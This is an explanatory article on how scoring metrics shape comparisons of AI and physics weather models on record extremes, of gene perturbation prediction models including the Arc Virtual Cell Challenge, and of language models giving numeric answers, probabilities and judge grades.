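Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, a paper from June, adapted the measure to extremes. They fit the distributions to the gaps between forecast and record and between outcome and record, then add up only the part of the CRPS above the record:

$$\text{twPCRPS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^\infty\bigl(\hat G_i(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y_i-t_i\}\bigr)^2dz,$$

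where $\hat G_i(z)$ is the fitted probability that the outcome is at most $z$ above the record.

The main objection to the potential CRPS is that it measures how good a forecast could become after an ideal correction, which is fitted to the same outcomes used for scoring. People who read the raw forecast don't get that correction. In a partial test, Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions for HRES and the AI model Pangu-Weather on 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of outcomes. The test is impossible for records because the fitted distributions contain only past outcomes, so they give any new record a probability of zero and every model gets the same score.

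### Three rankings of the same forecasts

In an October study, Biegert and colleagues applied all three metrics to the same forecasts from HRES and three AI models: Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora. The forecasts started at 708 times in 2022, a year outside the models' training data, and ran 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead. The study used the same monthly records from 1979 to 2017, over land excluding Antarctica. All four models started from the same analyses, which are estimates of the current state of the atmosphere, and the team also checked the forecasts against those analyses. This shared setup removes several differences that had made earlier studies hard to compare.

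HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted MSE for heat, cold and wind records at every lead time, and Pangu-Weather generally had the highest. At longer lead times, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models on the threshold-weighted MSE. Aurora was usually best on that metric, and Pangu-Weather often beat both HRES and GraphCast. HRES did not lead consistently on the potential CRPS for records. Aurora had the best score for heat at day 10, Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold at medium and long lead times, and the gaps between models on wind shrank as lead time increased.

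The heat records show why. The figures pool all lead times, and the last two columns give the share of each model's threshold-weighted MSE that comes from each kind of error:

| Model | Records missed | False alarms among forecast records | Records forecast per 100 observed | Score from misses | Score from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 | 7% | 86% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 | 60% | 31% |
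| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 | 28% | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 | 58% | 19% |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right and 11 were false alarms. The outcome-weighted MSE leaves out HRES's false alarms, while the threshold-weighted MSE penalizes them more heavily. Which model is better depends on how harmful a missed heatwave is compared with an unnecessary warning. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might prefer HRES, while one that would have to close its schools might prefer Aurora.

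Wind was harder for the AI models. All three missed more than 90% of wind records, while HRES missed 62%.

Realistic maps can't fully explain why HRES does better on observed records. In the storm example, even if only the cell where the rain falls is scored, putting the storm in one cell has an expected squared error of 50, compared with 25 for forecasting 5 mm. The outcome-weighted MSE rewards forecasts that lean towards the extreme, and HRES did lean that way for heat over land. For cold and wind, it forecast about as many records as occurred, so its lead there must have another source. HRES may contain more information about those records, especially at short lead times, or the AI forecasts may be more muted than the true mean. Biegert and colleagues also acknowledge that the verification data slightly favour HRES because they come from the same forecasting system.

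The result for heat also depends on the area evaluated. With the oceans and Antarctica included, HRES missed 84% of heat records and forecast only 36 for every 100 observed. Over this larger area, Aurora beat HRES on the outcome-weighted MSE for heat at every lead time, although Aurora forecast even fewer heat records.

### Miscalibration and discrimination

A model can score badly because it can't tell a dangerous day from an ordinary one, or because it can but attaches the wrong numbers to them. The second problem is much easier to fix. To separate them, an evaluator recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each one with roughly the average outcome among cases with similar forecasts, keeping the forecasts in order. Let $\bar S$ be the model's average score, $\bar S_r$ the score of the recalibrated forecasts and $\bar S_0$ the score from always forecasting the overall average. Then

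$$\bar S=\underbrace{\bar S_0}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{(\bar S_0-\bar S_r)}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{(\bar S-\bar S_r)}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

Uncertainty is the same for every model on the same data. Discrimination is how much lower the error of the recalibrated forecasts is than the error of always forecasting the plain average, so higher is better. Miscalibration is how much higher the error of the original forecasts is than that of the recalibrated ones. A temperature model that is exactly 4 degrees too cold every day has perfect discrimination and a miscalibration of 16 on squared error, and adding 4 degrees to every forecast would remove all of its error.

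Suppose a physics model puts the storm's rain in the left or the right cell at random. Whether it forecasts 10 mm or 0 mm for a cell, the average outcome there is 5 mm, so recalibration turns every forecast into 5 mm. The model's score of 100 consists of 50 for uncertainty, 0 for discrimination and 50 for miscalibration. The smooth forecast has the same uncertainty and discrimination but no miscalibration, so the physics model scores twice as badly even though the two forecasts contain the same information.

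Biegert and colleagues found something similar when they split the threshold-weighted MSE into components. Discrimination was about the same for all four models, though Pangu-Weather was consistently a little behind, and it fell with lead time. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, which rose steeply with lead time for HRES and far exceeded that of any AI model. So the forecasts contain roughly similar information about extremes, and the rankings differ mainly because the metrics penalise different kinds of miscalibration. The team gave no confidence intervals for these components, so small gaps in discrimination may not be meaningful.

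Miscalibration here means failing to be a good forecast of the mean. HRES was not designed to forecast the mean, and a forecaster who knows this can adjust for it. But someone who reads its map as showing the most reliable single number for each place will still be misled.

### Why two studies of 2020 disagreed

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on records set in 2020, as did the June paper by Biegert and colleagues, whose results favoured the AI models. On the potential CRPS for monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time, including rainfall and air pressure, which Zhang and colleagues hadn't tested.

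Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to address the forecaster's dilemma. One used only the cases in which both HRES and the version of GraphCast used for live forecasting predicted a record, and HRES still had the lower error. Choosing cases by the forecast avoids the dilemma, but requiring both models to predict a record excludes every false alarm that HRES raised alone, and HRES predicts records much more often than GraphCast.

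The other check, which is harder to dismiss, was to shift each model's forecasts up or down by multiples of their usual spread and measure, at each shift, the share of forecast records that occurred and the share of actual records that the model had forecast. Shifting lets a cautious model forecast more records, so caution alone can't explain a poor result. HRES still outperformed the AI models at all lead times.

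Part of the remaining disagreement is about which data to treat as the truth. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. This is common practice, and it checks each model against the data it was built around. They also checked HRES and the live versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES's analysis alone, and HRES again did better. The June paper checked everything against ERA5, on a much coarser grid.

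Van Velthoven and colleagues ran the 2020 comparison once with ERA5 as the truth and once with HRES's own analysis. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest RMSE when scored against its own analysis. The forecasts and the selected records were the same both times, so the evidence that physics models are better on temperature records is weak. The evidence is stronger for wind, because HRES had the lower error on observed wind records with either dataset, although that result still comes from scoring only the records.

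### Models trained on CRPS

Newer AI models avoid much of this problem by issuing an ensemble, as physics-based centres have long done. In the storm example, half of the ensemble's forecasts would put the rain on the left and half on the right. The ensemble's CRPS, summed over the two cells, is 5, while each of the three single maps has an expected CRPS of 10. A realistic map therefore no longer scores worse than a smooth one, and the ensemble scores better than all three. An evaluator can then compare an AI ensemble with a physics ensemble without first deciding whether the mean or a single run is the right target.

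Training on CRPS could give an AI model the same kind of advantage as training on MSE, since physics models don't optimise any score. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dealt with this by also including a statistically corrected version of the European centre's physics ensemble. They tested two AI ensembles on temperatures over land in 2022: Google's WeatherNext 2, which was trained on CRPS, and WeatherGen, which was trained differently.

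Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than the raw physics ensemble's, and the statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's CRPS by 14%. For the probability of a heat record, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the raw ensemble's, and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than any member of the raw physics ensemble had forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, every physics ensemble forecast from 36 and 12 hours before was too cool.

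A separate weakness of CRPS is that evaluators usually compute it cell by cell. An ensemble in which some forecasts have rain in both cells and others in neither would get the same score of 5 as the correct ensemble. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used the energy score, which accounts for how values in different places vary together, and the AI ensembles did better on that as well.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble for 2022 on a coarser grid. All four had a better threshold-weighted CRPS on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. The results for wind were mixed, and a small version of Google's GenCast model was 29% worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead. The AI models' advantage on heat grew as the threshold rose further above the old record, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations above it. But only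 28 observed cases were that extreme, and the physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms.

The forecaster's dilemma also applies to ensemble forecasts. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS for heat records was 21% better than the physics ensemble's, but about 99% of that gain came from cases in which no record fell. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored only the cases with a record, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a reader told that a model is "21% better on record heat" will probably assume that it gave better forecasts of the heatwaves that happened.

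Comparisons between ensembles also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and HRES's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The version of WeatherNext 2 in these tests was fine-tuned on HRES's analysis, and Wessel and colleagues found that much of its advantage on records vanished when they checked it against ERA5. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. They also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. On those readings, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was better than the physics ensemble's by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

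## Scoring predictions of thousands of values at once: models of gene perturbation

A single prediction of how cells will respond to an experiment can contain thousands of numbers, one for each gene. Most genes barely change, so a model can get nearly all the numbers right without knowing anything about the experiment. Biologists have argued for two years about whether the AI models in this field have learned any biology, and much of the argument is about metrics.

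In a gene perturbation experiment, biologists turn one gene down or up in a group of cells. They count the RNA copies of every gene in each cell to measure how active the genes are, then average the counts over cells with the same perturbation. They do the same for control cells, in which they target no gene. A model has to predict the averages for a perturbation that was not in its training data. Accurate predictions could replace some expensive laboratory work, such as early searches for drug targets.

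A typical perturbation significantly changed the activity of only 22 to 44 genes, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the Arc Institute's latest contest.

### Why predicting the average scores well

Suppose a cell has 1,000 genes, and turning one of them down raises ten others by 1 unit and leaves the rest alone. One model predicts no change at all. Another gets the ten affected genes exactly right but misses each of the other 990 by 0.15 units:

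| Prediction | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| No change | **0.010** | **0.010** |
| Ten genes right, small errors elsewhere | 0.022 | 0.149 |

Only the second model is useful to a biologist, but its MSE is more than twice as high and its MAE about fifteen times as high. As with the all-zero demand forecasts, predicting no change scores better because most genes barely change.

Training on MSE pushes models towards such answers. If a model gives a gene a 10% chance of rising by 1 unit and a 90% chance of not changing, its optimal forecast under MSE is a rise of 0.1. A model that is unsure about most genes will therefore predict something close to the average response, whichever gene the biologists turn down. Researchers call this mode collapse.

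The usual baseline is the mean baseline, which predicts each gene's average activity over all the perturbations in the training data every time. Under MSE, this is about the best prediction possible without using which gene was perturbed. It also captures changes that many perturbations share, such as a stress response.

### Deep models against simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models trained on large collections of cells: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The last three were not designed for this task, so the team added a linear step to turn their output into predictions. GEARS and CPA were built for perturbation data.

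One test used an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line called K562. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested on the other 62 pairs, and this was repeated with five random splits. The baseline predicted the effect of each pair by adding the changes measured for its two genes separately. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, measured by the square root of the summed squared errors over the 1,000 most active genes.

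Adding up single effects can't predict interactions, where perturbing two genes together has an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The team found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the deep models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts the gene activity of the control cells.

The harder test was to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. On 368 test cases from three datasets, none of the deep models in this test consistently beat the mean baseline or a simple linear model. A linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line consistently beat everything else, so data on other perturbations seem to help more than data on millions of unperturbed cells.

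Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that they used the models badly. They acknowledge that four datasets is a small sample. They also found that, for most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to the next, a result that doesn't depend on the choice of error metric.

### Metrics that reward the average

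*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argued that the mean baseline does so well largely because of the metrics. MSE dilutes the few genes that matter, as in the example above. The other common metric, Pearson delta, is the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from the control cells, so it ignores the size of the changes. It also favors the mean baseline, because perturbed cells often differ from control cells in ways that have little to do with the particular target gene. Predicting the average perturbed cell for every target gene therefore gets much of the direction right.

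In experiments that varied the gap between control and perturbed cells, the mean baseline's Pearson delta rose with the gap. The correlation between the two was 0.54 in simulated data, and 0.63 and 0.58 in two real datasets.

In one test, they randomly split the cells with each perturbation into halves and used one half, rather than a model, to predict the other. On one dataset, this "technical duplicate" had the worst MSE of all, even though it is close to repeating the experiment and so should beat any baseline.

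This is the same arithmetic that penalised a perfect physics model in the weather example. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the noise in each half's average for some gene, and let $d$ be the difference between the perturbation's true effect on that gene and the average effect of all perturbations. Against the second half, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{duplicate: } 2s^2,\qquad \text{mean baseline: } s^2+d^2.$$

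The duplicate has noise of its own, which was large in that dataset because each half contained only 32 cells. The baseline averages over so many cells that it has almost no noise. For the great majority of genes $d$ is close to zero, so the baseline scores better.

### Weighted MSE, step by step

The solution proposed by Mejia and colleagues is to give each gene $g$ a weight $w_g$, with the weights adding up to 1:

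$$\text{WMSE}=\sum_g w_g\,(x_g-y_g)^2.$$

They calculate the weights separately for every perturbation:

1. For each gene, compute a t-score, which is the difference between cells with this perturbation and all other perturbed cells, divided by the uncertainty of that difference.
2. Drop the sign, so that rises and falls count equally.
3. Rescale the results so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.
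4. Square them, which widens the gap between strongly and weakly affected genes.
5. Divide by the total.

Comparing against other perturbed cells instead of control cells gives little weight to changes common to all perturbations. Suppose that in the earlier example the ten affected genes get a 1 in step 3 and the others get 0.1. Squaring makes these 1 and 0.01, so the ten genes get about half of the total weight instead of 1%. The weighted MSE is then 0.50 for predicting no change and 0.011 for the model that found the ten genes.

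They also define a weighted version of R-squared. Let $\Delta_g$ be the gene's true difference from the average perturbed cell, $\hat\Delta_g$ the predicted difference, and $\bar\Delta$ the weighted average of the true differences:

$$R^2_w=1-\frac{\sum_g w_g(\Delta_g-\hat\Delta_g)^2}{\sum_g w_g(\Delta_g-\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

The mean baseline predicts $\hat\Delta_g=0$ for every gene, so the numerator is $\sum_g w_g\Delta_g^2$. The denominator is the same sum minus $\bar\Delta^2$, so it can't be larger than the numerator, and the baseline can never score above zero. The technical duplicate moves from last place to first.

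They then retrained GEARS with weighted MSE in place of ordinary MSE. On pairs of genes, its median weighted R-squared rose from −0.068 to 0.555, close to the technical duplicate. This was the easier task, because the training data included each gene in the pairs perturbed on its own. On genes that the training data had never targeted, the improvement was smaller, and the retrained model beat the mean baseline only on the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes.

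Weighted MSE has a weakness of its own, because its weights come from the measured outcome. As Gneiting's theorem on weighted metrics implies, this changes the optimal forecast. Take a gene with a 10% chance of rising by 1 unit, and give it a weight of 1 if it rises and 0.01 if it doesn't. Ignoring the small effect that one gene has on the total weight, the optimal forecast is

$$\frac{0.1\times 1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01}\approx 0.92,$$

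although the gene's expected rise is only 0.1. A missed effect is expensive and a false alarm costs almost nothing, much as when meteorologists score only the days that break records. Mejia and colleagues did confirm their result on an unweighted correlation, but they calculated it only over the genes that had really changed, so it leaves out false alarms too. More reassuringly, the retrained model's predictions varied from one perturbation to the next by about as much as the real measurements did, which they wouldn't if it had simply exaggerated everything.

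### What is still disputed

Nobody in this debate seems to doubt that the common metrics give the mean baseline inflated scores. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) compared this baseline with CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. The baseline scored higher than all three models on Pearson delta in every dataset. The paper attributes this result to systematic differences between perturbed and control cells. In one cell line, 46% of perturbed cells but only 25% of control cells were in one early phase of the cell cycle. In some popular datasets, the perturbed genes also have related functions, so the perturbations have similar effects.

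Using better metrics, Mejia and colleagues found a lot of skill that the old metrics had hidden in predictions for pairs of genes, but not much for new genes. Viñas Torné and colleagues designed their framework to focus on effects specific to each perturbation, and concluded that predicting new perturbations is substantially harder than the standard metrics suggest, though some methods partly recover the effects of groups of genes with related functions. The old metrics therefore explain why the baseline looked so good, but correcting them has not shown that the tested models were good.

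*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics and found that the choice of metric can reverse which perturbations look easy to predict. When predicted gene activity was compared directly with measured activity, correlations were above 0.95 on most datasets, and the models did best on perturbations that did almost nothing, since those cells look like control cells. When the comparison used changes from the control cells, the models did best on perturbations with large effects. A correlation of 0.95 on the direct comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model captures a perturbation's effect. The study also found that scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average the longer it was trained, and that no method worked consistently across cell types.

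Researchers also disagree about whether larger models will help. Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* that the main problem is too little data from different biological contexts, and that bigger models or more data of the same kind won't solve it.

The strongest recent evidence for large models comes from Google DeepMind's *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). CellGemma is a language model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. It predicts how a response will deviate from the population average, so it can't earn credit just by learning that average. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, measured by the correlation of gene changes, compared with 33% for a mean baseline and 31% for the best earlier model of similarly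 broad coverage. The team also used it to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for immune cells to attack. Some of these worked in the laboratory, although the effects varied between cell lines. These laboratory results don't depend on any error metric, but a few successes don't show how often the model is right.

### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells with 300 different genes turned down, and invited teams to predict the results for genes that it held back. More than 1,200 teams submitted entries. The Arc Institute scored them on three metrics:

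- **MAE** over all genes.
- **The differential expression score**, which measures how many of the significantly changed genes a model identifies.
- **The perturbation discrimination score**, which ranks how close a prediction is to the true result for its own target gene compared with the results for other target genes. Closeness is the sum of absolute differences over all genes.

According to LaPierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, a participant's account, the total score was the average of three metrics, each scaled so that the mean baseline got 0 and a perfect prediction got 1. Any result worse than the baseline counted as 0. Almost every entry was already worse than the baseline on MAE, so most teams could make their MAE much worse without lowering their total.

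Inflating predictions could also improve the discrimination score. Suppose that turning down gene A raises some other gene by 1 unit, and turning down gene B raises it by 0.1. A cautious model predicts a rise of 0.5 for gene A. That is 0.5 from the right answer but only 0.4 from the result for gene B, so the model fails to tell the two apart. Multiplying the prediction by 20 gives a rise of 10, which is 9 from the right answer and 9.9 from the result for gene B. The discrimination score improves, even though the absolute error has grown from 0.5 to 9.

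The same thing happens with thousands of genes. Write $x_g$ for the predicted change of gene $g$ and $y_{pg}$ for its true change under perturbation $p$. Once the predictions are larger than any true change, the distance becomes

$$\sum_g|x_g-y_{pg}|=\sum_g|x_g|-\sum_g \operatorname{sign}(x_g)\,y_{pg}.$$

Only the second sum affects the ranking, because the first is the same for every perturbation. The second sum depends only on the predicted directions. Inflating a forecast removes the penalty for being too cautious but adds no information about the cell.

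During the contest, teams found that they could multiply their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or by taking logarithms, according to *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025). The same source says that in some cases transformed random data scored higher than the top models. The third-placed team openly chose a scaling factor to improve its discrimination score. According to LaPierre, the winner's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's but still the lowest among the top ten.

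The three metrics also had very different ranges in practice. When LaPierre split the real cells in half, as Mejia and colleagues had, and used one half to predict the other, the differential expression score was only about 39%, because many of the supposedly changed genes were noise. The total averaged the three metrics equally, but the second-placed team calculated that discrimination had about twice the effective weight of differential expression.

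The Arc Institute said that the sensitivity to scale was not "a bug per se" and that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on differential expression. Simple methods also did well. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a method from 1970 that came 15th.

### What the organisers changed

The organisers thought it would be unfair to change the scoring during the contest, so they added a separate $100,000 Generalist Prize. They took the 50 final entries with the highest totals, ranked them on seven metrics, and gave the prize to Altos Labs, which had the best average rank. The prize rewarded all-round quality only among entries that had already done well on the original score, so a cautious model with a good MAE but a low total would not have qualified.

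The organizers concluded that no single metric captures a model's quality, and that improving one sometimes made another worse. For 2026 they replaced the three metrics with six because, in the Arc Institute's words, a narrow score "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". They also made the task harder by giving teams no perturbation data from the contest's cell lines, only the undisturbed state of the cells. The public leaderboard used three cell lines and the final ranking used three others, so teams couldn't tune their entries on the cells that decided the result.

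Illumina (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced in November that its AI laboratory had won the competition. DeepTech reports that the laboratory scored 0.4399, well ahead of the second-placed team's 0.3348, but the next six teams were within 0.0198 of each other. The Arc Institute found that changing how the same predicted averages were turned into individual cells could change the total score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

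Adding more metrics didn't stop the models from exaggerating. On the leaderboard data, the winning model predicted a median of about 500 significantly changed genes per perturbation, more than ten times the real number. The models also still relied on the average in another form. For the same target gene, the top ten models' predictions for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses.

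### With the cap and without it

The cap let a team climb the 2025 contest's ranking by multiplying its predictions by a constant, but removing the cap alone would not have fixed the contest. If the MAE scale had continued below zero, an MAE 37 times the baseline's would have scored about −36, too low for perfect results on the other two metrics to offset. LaPierre calculates that all of the top 50 entries would have had negative totals. The mean baseline scores zero by definition, so it would have beaten all fifty, even though it makes the same prediction whichever gene is turned down. The MAE penalty would have outweighed whatever the teams had learned about individual genes.

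The Arc Institute's wrap-up mentions a possible fix, a discrimination score that first rescales predictions to a matching overall size. Inflating a forecast would then not improve its score. MAE could be reported uncapped, outside the total score, so that biologists who need the actual size of a change could see that the 2025 winner's predictions were no use for that.

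## Scoring language models that answer with a number or a probability

A language model writes a number the way it writes a sentence, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and some models treat each digit as a token. At every step the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a complete number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore has a predictive distribution over numeric answers even if the user sees only one of them. How the software picks that answer determines which functional of the distribution the user gets.

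### One distribution, four answers

Suppose a user asks a model how many units a shop will sell, and the model gives 18 a probability of 35%, 24 a probability of 20%, 52 a probability of 25% and 57 a probability of 20%. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. If each digit is a token, the most likely first digit is 5, with 45%, so greedy decoding starts with 5 and ends with 52. The most likely whole number is 18. If the user draws many answers at random instead, their median will be close to 24 and their mean close to 35.5. If the model's probabilities are right, these answers can expect the following scores, with the best in each column in bold:

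| Answer | How the user gets it | Exactly right | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Most likely number | **35%** | 17.5 | 600 |
| 24 | Median of many samples | 20% | **15.7** | 426 |
| 35.5 | Mean of many samples | 0% | 16.9 | **294** |
| 52 | Greedy decoding | 25% | 18.5 | 566 |

The greedy answer is not the best of the four on any of these metrics. A single random sample would have an expected MSE of 588, twice the variance, for the same reason that a single run of a perfect physics model has a higher expected MSE than the mean of many runs.

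Language models are trained to predict the next token. Unlike squared or absolute error, that loss doesn't account for how far apart two numbers are, so the functional still has to be chosen when the model answers. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, treat this choice as a setting to tune for each application. They trained small networks to write out numbers token by token, and on most real-world regression tasks these did better than networks that output a single number directly.

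The mean is hard to estimate from samples because a language model always gives absurdly large numbers a tiny probability. If 99 samples are 35 and one is 350,000, the median is 35 but the mean is about 3,535. Song and Bahri found that drawing more samples could increase the mean's error, because it gave more chances of getting an outlier. Training the network to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on every digit reduced the problem.

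A common fix is to lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely and so changes the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, token probabilities of 70% and 30% become roughly 84% and 16%. In the shop example, the median of the samples moves from 24 to 52. A reported "median of 20 samples" is therefore ambiguous unless the temperature is also given.

Sampling a hundred answers per question also takes a lot of computation. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether they could avoid this sampling. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open language model, series of numbers as text. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the mean and median of 100 sampled answers, as well as the greedy answer, from the model's internal activations before it had written anything.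 On series between −1 and 1, the probes' MSE was 0.006 for both the mean and the median and 0.015 for the greedy answer.

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer was hardest to recover because it is a by-product of writing the number digit by digit. That fits the example above, where 52 is the greedy answer only because 57 shares its first digit. But part of the gap arises because greedy answers vary more. Predicting the average of the past values gave an MSE of 0.065 for the greedy answer and 0.035 for the easier targets. The probes recover what the model would answer, which may be far from the actual outcome. They were also less well calibrated on kinds of data they weren't trained on.

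### Language models as judges

Developers now routinely use one language model to grade another's answers, for instance on a scale from 1 to 9. The judge assigns a probability to each possible grade, but most evaluations keep only the most likely one.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mode of a judge's grade distribution with its probability-weighted mean. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models. Each judge picked the better of two responses to a prompt, and its picks were checked against human preferences from the RewardBench and MT-Bench datasets. A correct pick earned 1 point, a tie half a point and a wrong pick nothing. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

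These are the results when the judge grades each response separately and doesn't explain its reasoning first:

| Judge | Summary | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench MSE | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mode | 84.0% | 0.118 | 80.5% | 0.145 |
| GPT-4o | Mean | 88.0% | 0.102 | 83.2% | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mode | 72.2% | 0.192 | 71.9% | 0.142 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 79.3% | 0.155 | 81.5% | 0.104 |

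Nearly all of the accuracy gained on RewardBench by using the mean grade instead of the mode comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs. The mean grades in those pairs usually still differed slightly, and the response with the higher mean was the better one 72% of the time, compared with the 50% credit that a tie earns. Breaking the ties therefore accounts for about 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

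If the human preference is coded as 0 or 1, accuracy rewards a judge for naming a winner whenever it is more than 50% sure, while MSE rewards it for reporting exactly how sure it is. A tie amounts to a forecast of 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. Naming an outright winner that is right 72% of the time has an expected squared error of 0.28. Breaking GPT-4o's ties with full confidence would therefore raise its accuracy but worsen its MSE.

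This can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues also tried summarizing the judge's distribution over grades by its first percentile, which gives a response a low grade if the judge sees even a 1% chance that it deserves one. With Llama on MT-Bench, the first percentile was more accurate than the mode (79.2% to 71.9%) but had a slightly worse MSE (0.147 to 0.142). Part of the reason may be that accuracy counted only the pairs on which all human raters agreed, while MSE included the disputed pairs, where picking an outright winner is often wrong.

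Asking a judge model to explain itself first narrows its distribution over grades. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.039 after an explanation and 0.103 without one. Once the model has written one line of reasoning, it mostly settles on the grade that follows from it, so using the mean of the distribution helps less. In the two settings where judges gave grades, skipping the explanation improved results with the mean in 30 of 40 cases. But skipping it hurt badly when a small model had to name the better response without grading either, with one model's accuracy on MT-Bench falling from 75.4% to 33.4%.

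Using the most likely grade has another problem when the grades serve as measurements. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advert was. The answers clustered on a few values, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most adverts either a 1 or an 8. Training text may be partly responsible, since in one large collection "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, gave better measurements, but this helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one grade, and larger models often concentrated their probability more.

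### Probabilities of yes-or-no events

Evaluators often ask a language model for the probability that something will happen. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model reports $x$. If the evaluator scores the absolute gap between the report and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, the expected score is

$$0.7(1-x)+0.3x=0.7-0.4x,$$

which keeps falling until $x=1$. The median of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 is 1, so absolute error rewards claiming certainty. Squared error, which for probabilities is the Brier score, rewards the mean, and the mean is 0.7:

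| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | **0.21** |
| 1 | **0.30** | 0.30 |

Absolute error would rank an honest model below one that rounds every probability to 0 or 1. Accuracy has a related fault, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 count as the same prediction.

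CRPS gives the same score as the Brier score if the evaluator treats the 0.7 as a probability. The forecaster's cumulative distribution is then 0.3 between 0 and 1, and its squared gap from the outcome's step function is $(x-y)^2$. If the evaluator instead treats 0.7 as a point forecast of the outcome, CRPS becomes absolute error and again rewards certainty.

Brier scores should be compared with a baseline because they tend to be small when events are rare. If 5% of events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, so a model that scores 0.06 looks excellent but does worse than that constant forecast. Questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events, are often about rare outcomes. In a market on which of 30 basketball teams will win a title, a forecast that gives every team a 1-in-30 chance scores about 0.03 per team.

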